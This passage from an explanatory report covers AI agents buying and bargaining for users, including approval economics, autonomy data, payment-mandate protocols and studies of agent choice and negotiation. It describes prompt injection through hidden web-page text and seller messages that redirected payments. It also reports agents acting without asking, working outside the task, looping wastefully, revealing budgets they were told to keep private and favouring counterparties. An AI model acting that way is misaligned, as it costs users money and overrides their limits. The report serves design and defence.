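In both models, catching an error stops the damage. That assumption holds for a stuck data job, but not for a non-refundable holiday, which the system booked within minutes. A check after 1.4 hours would have come too late to recover the money.

The hourly formula doesn't work for irreversible mistakes. Suppose the system makes *q* of them per hour and each costs *K* when it happens. The total cost per hour is then *c*/*T* + *qK*. The second term doesn't contain *T*, so checking more often doesn't reduce it, and the total is lowest with no checks. Checking can still prevent these mistakes, but it has to happen before the system acts.

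An approval beforehand is worth its cost *c* if

*c* < *pwK*,

where *w* is the probability that the proposed act is wrong and *p* is the probability that the user notices. For the $2,700 package, suppose that 2% of proposed bookings are useless to the user, who catches half of them. The approval is then worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $2,700 = $27, far more than $2 of the user's time. For a $6 paperback it is worth 6 cents.

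Shavit and colleagues suggested that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate. They also imagined a user who asks for help with a Japanese cheesecake and finds that the system has bought a plane ticket to Japan. They left open whether forming a legal contract should always require the user's approval. On the arithmetic above, the answer seems to be no, since buying a paperback also forms a contract. But *K* is not always the price shown. A free trial that turns into an annual subscription costs nothing today, so a rule requiring approval only above $50 would not cover it.

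*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, turns this distinction into a rule about permissions. A trusted system would have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. A travel system could then search for months on a standing permission but would have to request access to payment before each purchase. The user would lose some convenience, mainly because the system could miss bargains that appear while the user is asleep.

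### How long users leave systems alone

The best public measurements of AI systems running unattended come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's system for writing software. It measured how long each turn lasted. A turn begins when the system starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

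The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause, along with growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. These figures are nearly a year old, and users may well leave systems alone for longer now. Anthropic later reported that people were spending an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which would mean a lot of approvals if they had to approve each action individually.

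People with fewer than 50 sessions let the system act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action before it happens to letting the system run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

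That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that changes this. And people who dislike the product presumably stop using it before their 750th session. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but the figures don't measure how closely anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

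On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to request approval before acting. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions were because the system was slow, hanging or doing too much.

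Most programmers in these data handed over control for under a minute before getting it back, which is hard to reconcile with a sweeping version of the reversal claim. It's less clear what the data imply about shopping. Anthropic also looked at individual tool calls by its business customers' systems and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but a low percentage can still include consequential actions. A holiday booking might involve a hundred tool calls, of which only one, the $2,700 payment, is irreversible.

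Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the model above supports it for acts that are cheap or easy to undo. The model doesn't support it for expensive acts that are final. Programmers can usually test code and discard it, and Anthropic notes that supervision may work differently where results are harder to check.

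### When systems don't stop, or don't ask

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied how handovers go wrong from the user's point of view. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted something as a delegation failure only if the system handled the task in a way the user didn't expect or want, so simple inability, such as failing to fix a bug, didn't count. They developed 23 categories of failure, partly by hand and partly with a language model, which then labelled the whole collection. About 95% of the failures the model reported matched human labels, but it missed about a third of the failures that people had identified.

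The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The largest group, at 29.0%, concerned when systems stop and what they use up along the way:

- 15.4% were systems that kept running without getting anywhere
- 9.1% were systems that used far more resources than the task deserved
- 4.5% were systems that stopped before the job was done.

One user of the programming tool Cursor reported that it had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Whatever happened, this is a good reason to put the limit in the harness, where a counter can end the loop no matter what text the model generates.

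In 4.2% of the failures, the system didn't ask before a consequential or hard-to-reverse act. In 1.2%, it asked when it should have carried on, and in another 7.5%, it did work outside the task. The discount club could probably fit either the first or the last category.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often a typical task fails. In a second study, in July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short written scenarios and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. Each person judged five categories, so each category got only 14 to 17 judgements. The ranking of failures by experience had practically no correlation with the ranking by number of Reddit complaints. Running on without progress was common by both measures, though, and 11 of the 17 people who judged it had experienced it.

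This problem may also be becoming more common relative to other failures. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about systems that ignored instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them longer tasks, which create more opportunities for waste. A search for research on systems that keep running without making progress found no agreed name for the problem and only three papers that proposed remedies, none of which dealt with systems acting for a user.

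People expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and this is the finding that matters most for check-ins. The rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, and failing to ask permission was among the failures rated both serious and hard to spot. These ratings were people's impressions of scenarios, and people may rate a failure as worse because they imagine it as invisible. If the pattern is real, *L* is high where *p* is low. With *L* at $160 instead of $40, and *p* at 0.25, the best interval in the earlier example drops from 1.4 hours to about 16 minutes. Checking that often would defeat the purpose of delegating for most people, so rules that stop the system automatically seem better than more frequent checks.

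Some users already set limits of their own. One participant now caps the time and the number of attempts, and requires approval before the system expands a task. But the most common remedy was to reword the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term fixes. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the system's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite the instructions or check the work by hand. They may have learned what works or just picked what was quickest. Rewording is weaker protection than restricting permissions, because the model can fail to follow an instruction but can't spend from an account it has no access to.

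### Taking control back early

Limits and stopping rules cover the situations that somebody anticipated. For the rest, the user needs a way to stop the system while it is working. Shavit and colleagues wanted users to be able to halt the whole operation at any time, or just one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing the system's access to a bank account. They added that the system should not be able to obstruct the attempt.

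Stopping a system is easy if it has only been reading web pages, but harder if it is halfway through a sequence of acts. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a system that is switched off after sending two of the invitations for a five-person meeting. They suggest preparing a fallback, such as a script that tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The same problem can involve more money when a system books a holiday in separate pieces. If the user stops it after it has paid for the flights but before it has found a hotel, they are left with flights and nowhere to stay. A good stop button would block new purchases but still let the system cancel what it has just bought, if the seller allows that.

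The user also has to be able to stop every system working on the task. If the assistant has passed the hotel search to a second system, switching off the assistant may leave the second one running. Shavit and colleagues would require that the original user can stop these additional systems too. Tomašev and colleagues would have each system pass on only those of its permissions that the next one needs. They also propose automatic circuit breakers that disable credentials along the whole chain at once if a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, without waiting for the user to respond.

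In their design, software may hand a failing task to another system if the work is reversible. If the work is critical and irreversible, it must stop immediately or go to a human. Tasks could bounce back and forth between mediocre systems, so they suggest cooling-off periods before a task can move again. They also suggest that agreements compensate whoever was doing the work if the user cancels. For short, predictable tasks with little at stake, they accept that the overhead of these measures would exceed the task's value.

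Tomašev and colleagues describe an untested design, and parts of it, such as open markets in which systems bid for tasks, are very different from a shopping assistant with a spending limit. Even a perfect version would control only the user's side of the transaction. If the user revokes permission at noon, the system can't place any more orders, but the travel site still has the order it accepted at 11:59.

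## How a system proves what its user authorised

When software sends an order to a travel site, nothing in the order shows whether a customer wanted a holiday or a thief is running a script with a stolen card number. The bank that pays for the order can't tell either. If the user complains about the discount club a month later, everyone involved will need to know what the user allowed.

Payment companies are trying to prove what a user authorised by recording the user's mandate, including its limits and expiry, in a form others can check. Google launched one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. Older articles describe three records called intent, cart and payment mandates. According to FARIGATE, which makes software for checking mandates, version 0.2 instead has a checkout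 mandate for what the system may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay.

### Fingerprints and signatures

AP2 depends on two standard cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a kind of fingerprint for text. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing "$2,700" to "$2,701" in a long contract produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same number.

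The other is the digital signature. The signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. They use the private key to compute a signature for a particular text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that person was.

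### Buying the holiday while the user watches

Suppose first that the user waits while the system books. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work as follows:

1. The system picks a package, and the travel site sends back a signed checkout with the items, the total and whatever terms the site includes.
2. The system writes the two mandates. The checkout mandate contains the site's signed checkout and its hash. The payment mandate names the seller, the amount and the card, and contains the same hash.
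3. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen on the user's phone, displays both. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them.
4. The system sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The travel site receives the token and the checkout mandate, checks that the checkout is the one it sent, and asks its payment processor to charge the token.
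6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The site and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shared hash stops anyone from using an approval for a $2,700 holiday to pay for a $2,700 television. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which fits AP2 into a wider standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

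AP2 treats the system itself as a potential attacker. A language model may write the mandates, but the confirmation screen must run on ordinary code with no model involved. The payment companies receive only the hash of the order, but they could work out what was ordered by hashing thousands of likely orders and looking for a match. To protect privacy, the site must use a signature method with a random element, which makes the hash unpredictable.

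### Buying it while the user is away

A user who wants to go to bed has to give approval before anyone knows which package the system will find. AP2 handles this with open mandates, which the user approves on the trusted screen. Open mandates contain limits instead of a particular purchase. They also contain the system's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them. When the system finds a package, it writes closed mandates for that package and signs them with its private key. The seller and the payment companies then check that the closed mandates fit within the open ones.

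| Record | Contents | Who signs, user present | Who signs, user absent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Items, total, terms | Seller | Seller | Seller, when it comes back |
| Open mandates | Limits, expiry, the system's public key | Not needed | User or developer | Seller and payment companies |
| Closed checkout mandate | The signed checkout and its hash | User or developer | System | Seller |
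| Closed payment mandate | Seller, amount, card, the same hash | User or developer | System | Payment companies |
| Receipts | Success or error, hash of the closed mandate | Seller and processor | Seller and processor | Whoever examines a dispute |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, seller, card and payment date, among other things. In its worked example, the open mandate has a $200 cap and expires after an hour. The system signs a $199 payment to the only permitted seller 13 seconds after the mandate is created.

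The cap applies to each payment separately, and a mandate can allow repeat payments. A user who approves 12 monthly payments of up to $3,000 each has approved up to $36,000, unless the mandate also includes a total budget.

For a single purchase, the system is responsible for not using a mandate twice, and it must wait for a signed rejection before it tries again. A travel site can't enforce this because it doesn't see what the system has bought elsewhere. The credential provider is better placed to enforce it if all the payments go through it.

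The signatures leave a record of who did what, which can be used in the reversal claim. When the user is away, no person signs for the package itself, but every closed mandate must still trace back to an approval on a trusted screen. That approval may be weeks old and very broad.

### Turning "a holiday for under $3,000" into a mandate

The price is the easy part. The cap is 300000, because AP2 counts in cents. (The definition asks for a whole number, but the short example beside it gives a maximum of 100.50, so somebody will probably get the units wrong sooner or later.)

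The holiday is harder to specify in a mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit what the system buys only by listing permitted sellers and acceptable items, identified by product number. That works for trainers in a known size, but a user who asks for "a holiday" hasn't seen any packages yet. The system could search first and have the user sign a list of acceptable packages, but the user would then have to do much of the choosing. Or the mandate could leave out the list of items, but it would then permit anything those sellers offer for up to $3,000.

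Google's travel example at the launch avoided the problem. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, the traveller set a budget, let the system coordinate flights and hotels, and then approved both bookings at once. Google's example of an unattended purchase was buying concert tickets.

A list of items might have kept the user out of the discount club. The checkout has to match the list exactly, so it would fail if the site listed the membership separately from the package. But it would pass if the site included the membership only in the package's terms. None of the limits AP2 defines covers refunds or charges that the seller renews, although the signed checkout can include a returns policy.

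Developers can define new limits, such as "no recurring charges", if they also specify how to test them. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a seller whose software doesn't recognise a limit to treat it as failed. The seller can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the final checkout, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes. This is the safer default, but users who set a new limit will be interrupted often until most sellers adopt it.

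### What a valid signature proves

A valid chain of signatures proves that someone used a particular key to sign particular limits, that nobody has altered those limits since, and that the purchase falls within them. This is weaker than the "non-repudiable proof of intent" that the introduction to AP2 promises, which would mean that the user could not plausibly deny having wanted the purchase. The chain is still useful, because a thief who knows only the card number can't produce one, and a user whose own key was used to sign a $3,000 limit will have trouble claiming later that the limit was $2,000.

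What a signature proves depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user's device signs with a digital credential from an issuer the seller trusts. In the other, the developer signs after getting the user's consent on its own screen. The second is simpler, and AP2's worked examples of open mandates use it, but the signature then proves only that the developer vouches for the user's approval. That may satisfy a travel site, but in a dispute between the user and the developer, it is only the developer's word. The developer also has to keep the key where the model can't use it, or the system could approve its own limits.

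Even a signature made with the user's own key doesn't prove that the user understood what they authorised. Someone can confirm "$3,000 maximum, this seller, one hour" in a second without checking whether they can get a refund. The signature also doesn't prove that the system chose well, since a $2,950 package passes the same checks as an identical one at $2,400.

A valid signature also does not show that nobody misled the system. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling AI systems to prefer a certain hotel, an attack known as prompt injection. If the system follows the text, it signs for the hotel with its genuine key and every check succeeds. The mandate still limits the system to spending at most $3,000, and only with permitted sellers. The attack is worse if the system reads the hidden text before the user signs the mandate, because the system writes the limits. It could be misled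 into adding an attacker's shop to the list of permitted sellers, and only a user who reads the list could catch this.

### Separate credentials for the user, the system and the grant

AP2 leaves the step from the user's sentence to the written limits outside its scope. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, paid more attention to it, as part of a general scheme that also covers tasks other than payments. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people use one account to sign in to many sites, or let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline. Their scheme has three tokens:

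- The user's ID token comes from the sign-in provider and identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the system and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the two. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other tokens, the scope of the permission, and an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation.

Because the grant is separate, the user can withdraw it without changing either identity, or give an assistant different permissions for work and home. The description of the system is also useful. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's text-only system that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's records, including a video it can't process. The system's diagnosis includes a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of the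 system's limitations, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Ordinary software can't easily tell whether a given click belongs to a task such as "book a holiday", but it can enforce a list of resources, such as one card and three websites, even after someone has fooled the model. South and colleagues therefore propose that users write their limits in plain language, then review a language model's translation of them into formal rules about resources.

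They acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors, especially in long sets of rules, and that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading. They didn't test the design on users, so how often these problems would occur is unknown. User approval seems likely to be the weakest point in AP2 too, where users also approve limits drafted by a model.

Their scheme reduces privacy because a sign-in provider that handles every authorisation can track which services the user's system visits. Alternatively, the user can hold a credential and show it directly, revealing only the necessary facts. AP2 uses such credentials, so a seller need not learn which other sellers were on the list. The $3,000 cap is in the payment mandate, which the seller doesn't have to check. But that mandate can pass through the seller inside the payment token, so hiding the cap from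 the seller would take some care.

### Recording the terms

A mandate can prove the user's limits without preserving the seller's terms. If a signed checkout only links to those terms, the signature protects the link, but the seller can still change the text it leads to. The Legal Context Protocol addresses this problem. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution, launched it with the software company Integra Ledger on June 24, 2026 (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*).

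The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the system retrieves the terms before paying and checks them against the hash the seller quoted. The payment record includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Suppose the discount club allowed cancellation within 30 days when the system joined, but its website now gives 14. The user can hash both versions and show that only the saved copy matches the hash in the payment record.

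A draft from before the launch, Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, sets out four levels. At the first, the seller simply publishes its terms at a standard web address. The second adds the hash, the third adds the buyer's signature on it, and the fourth adds the governing law and a method for resolving disputes. Even a signed acceptance, according to the appendix, doesn't settle every question about whether the system had authority to accept. (What such an acceptance is worth in law is a separate matter.)

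Accounts differ on whether the Legal Context Protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't slow or block deals.

The likely explanation is in Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, an advisory part of the same draft. It recommends that buyers give their systems rules about when to stop before signing, such as when the price exceeds a cap, the system has never dealt with the seller, or the legal jurisdiction is unfamiliar. The buyer's software therefore makes the stop, and only if someone has set it up to do so. Another AI system, called a "supervisor agent", may also give the approval in place of a person.

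How much this protects the user depends on the rules they choose. The sample policy in the Legal Context Protocol draft requires human approval above $10,000, which suits a company's software contract, but the whole holiday would fall below that threshold. A buyer could set a limit on recurring obligations, which might catch the club. But the policy software reads only structured fields, such as the price and the jurisdiction. It ignores the prose of the terms by design, so that hidden instructions there can't influence it. As a result, a renewal clause in paragraph 14 can't trigger the limit unless the seller has repeated it in a structured field.

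### Rival schemes and identity wallets

The card networks and other payment companies have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe both date from autumn 2025. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for comment. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the framework would let sellers, card issuers and networks see what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today.

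| Scheme | What its record is meant to show |
|---|---|
| AP2 | Someone approved these limits, and the purchase fits them |
| OpenAI and Stripe | This seller may charge this token up to a set amount before a set time |
| Visa | The software visiting the site is a recognised system and not an unknown bot |
| EMVCo (draft) | What the cardholder authorised |
| Legal Context Protocol | Which terms applied to the payment |

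Some of these complement each other. Visa's check could get a system into a shop that blocks unknown bots, and AP2 could then show what the system may buy there. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) expects that no single protocol will win. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). For now, coverage is patchy. Under UCP, for example, AP2 applies only if both the seller and the shopping platform support it.

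The European Union's digital identity wallet, an app in which people keep official credentials and show them to others, could fill a different gap. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the European project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, see such wallets as a foundation of trust for AI systems. AP2 already has a method for signing mandates with a credential from a digital wallet, so it could work with the EU wallet.

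The wallet would be especially useful when the user is acting for someone else. Suppose an office assistant with no power to buy anything for the firm tells a system to book a $2,700 trip on the firm's account. The assistant's key is genuine, the limits are clear and the purchase fits them, so AP2's checks could all succeed. But the assistant can't pass on authority they don't have. A wallet could hold a signed statement from the firm about who may spend its money and how much, and the travel site could ask to see it before accepting the booking.

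## How well systems choose and bargain for their users

A system can keep to its mandate and still serve the user badly. It may have too little information about the user and book a party resort for someone who wanted quiet. It may also favour whichever offer comes first, or bargain worse than the seller's software. The developer may also have a reason to steer it towards certain sellers.

The best argument for delegating anyway is that software doesn't get tired of looking. Suppose that sites charge anything from $2,400 to $3,000 for the same package, with every price in that range equally likely. Someone who checks *n* sites and takes the cheapest can expect to pay

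$2,400 + $600/(*n* + 1).

A person who gives up after three sites pays $2,550 on average, while a system that checks 30 pays about $2,419. But a system that accepts the first offer pays $2,700 on average, more than the person. So the benefit depends on whether the system compares offers and whether it uses the right criteria.

### Guessing what the user wants

An instruction such as "book a holiday" leaves out most of what the user cares about, partly because the user hasn't thought about it yet. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a set of long shopping tasks, measures how well systems perform when the customer's wishes are hidden and scattered. One simulated customer is a logistics coordinator in Chicago who goes climbing before work. The system can search the shop or ask the customer questions.

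Across 662 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was 46% to 68% accurate, depending on the kind of wish involved, and GPT-5 mini was 25% to 42% accurate. Opus was also more accurate than GPT-5.4 for every kind of wish, even though GPT-5.4 typically asked its first question almost at once and Opus typically asked about halfway through, after more searching.

### Choosing from a page of products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to find out what influences a system's choice among products on a page. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers gave a model a picture of the page and told it to pick something that would suit a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and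 badges.

They then fitted a standard statistical model called a conditional logit. It gives each product a score *U*, to which every feature contributes, and the probability that the system picks product *j* is

exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)].

If a product gained the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, its seller could charge 92% more and Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it as often as before. For this model, the badge adds 1.060 to a product's score, and the score falls by 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price, so the badge offsets a price increase by a factor of exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92. The table gives the price rise that each change would offset, calculated in the same way from the published estimates.

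| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gain the "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The models' choices were affected by the row an item appeared in, which, unlike ratings and reviews, is not reasonable evidence of quality. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced this effect, and some of it remained when they received a plain data list instead of a picture. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price, so users who care about price may benefit from saying so. A "Sponsored" label made the models less likely to choose an item, reducing a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

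Some mistakes were more basic. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 higher in 28.7% of trials.

The product the user gets also depends on the model. Claude picked one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models picked it in about 25%. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. The instruction was the same throughout, which supports the part of the reversal claim about who chooses the means.

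Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points.

A later audit, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), also found that models favour the first option, but estimated that position is worth much less. When models had only price to go on, position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded to price and 14% for GPT-4o mini. For two small models that mostly ignored price, it was worth more than 80%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap, since position can matter more when a system must weigh products that differ in several ways. People favour the top of a page too, and Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers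 in the same shop, so their results don't show that a user would have chosen better.

### A market with systems on both sides

Sellers use AI systems as well. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, and gave each of them a system. The customer's system searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays. The researchers measured the benefit to the customer as

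*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *V* is what meeting the customer's need is worth, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with parking, so *V* is $40. An $18 meal with parking is worth $22 to them, but a $15 meal without parking leaves them $15 worse off. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, though it does capture the problem with a bargain on the wrong thing.

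When the researchers gave each system the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When systems had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu. This is decent evidence that AI systems reduce the time and effort of searching. A system can ask a dozen restaurants about parking, while a person would have to phone them.

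Longer lists of search results made the outcomes worse. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took the first proposal in every trial. In the holiday example, they would pay closer to $2,700 than $2,419. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. A developer could probably fix some of this by requiring the system to collect several proposals before it pays.

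The order of search results, however, hardly affected the larger models, which seems to conflict with the results from the mock shop. But the lists in this test contained only three identical businesses, so the models had less to keep track of.

Some businesses in the simulation cheated by using fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating business when the attack used hidden instructions. All these results date from October 2025, and the simulation did not allow anyone to learn from a bad meal.

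### Bargaining against another system

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products, from electronics to houses. They gave the seller's system an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer's system a budget. To measure the effect of unequal strength, they first put DeepSeek-R1 on both sides and then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, while weaker sellers accepted 6.9% to 14.1% less.

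These percentages come from only 39 negotiations, and the average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million. A few expensive properties must account for most of that average, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a weak system would cost someone booking a hotel.

Buyers' systems bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some systems told the seller their budget, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and several models ended up paying more than the list price. A $3,000 limit could therefore become the seller's target. The developer could keep the limit in the harness, where the model can't reveal it, but the model would then waste time on packages it can't buy.

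In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a supplier and a business customer. They separated the value a deal creates from how the two sides divide it. For example, if goods cost the seller $60 and are worth $100 to the buyer, a sale creates a surplus of $40. At a price of $84, the buyer gets $16, or 40% of the surplus.

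More capable models created more value. Excluding losses from delay, the top models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the weakest group achieved 91.0%. The weakest group also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the top models never did.

The split of the surplus depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. So a user who pays for a stronger model is better protected against terrible deals, but doesn't necessarily get a larger share of good ones.

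The instructions mattered even more, in particular what they told each system about the cost of waiting. A classic bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) shows why. Two sides take turns to propose a split, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by *b* for the buyer and by *s* for the seller. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If the buyer goes first, the buyer's share is

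(1 − *s*)/(1 − *bs*).

With both factors at 0.9, the buyer gets 52.6%. If the buyer is more patient, with *b* = 0.95, this rises to 69.0%.

Liang and Xu changed a system's patience by changing a number in its prompt. These numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the systems' shares. A user in a hurry could therefore tell the system to bargain as if there were plenty of time. However, the systems in the experiment knew each other's patience, while a real seller has no particular reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no rush.

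### Trials with real goods and money

Anthropic has tried both selling and trading outside simulations. In *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but lost money. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discount codes to people who argued for them.

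Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a better-run shop. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, added tools for tracking costs, and made the system research prices before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second Claude system, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff could still talk the systems into bad ideas. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

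Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them treat customers like friends. In a shop, the customer is the counterparty, so the system was helping the wrong side. Cheong, Hua and colleagues call this third-party capture in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. A human estate agent might favour a buyer who promises future business. A model can favour the counterparty without any such motive, because it processes the counterparty's messages together with its user's instructions and its training rewards it for being responsive to both.

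Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI systems to represent both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Systems based on Claude Opus 4.5 then traded for them without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One system bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which matched his taste but not his needs. In a survey afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though the participants were volunteers at an AI company and each had $100 of its money to spend.

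The company also ran three more markets with the same people and belongings, but without exchanging anything. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus. Comparing prices for the same item, Anthropic estimates that a seller with Opus received $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, which is substantial given the median price of $12. These estimates come from simulated deals, because everyone in the real market had Opus.

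People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice a disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split among so few people, so they may still have noticed a little.

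### Shadow principals

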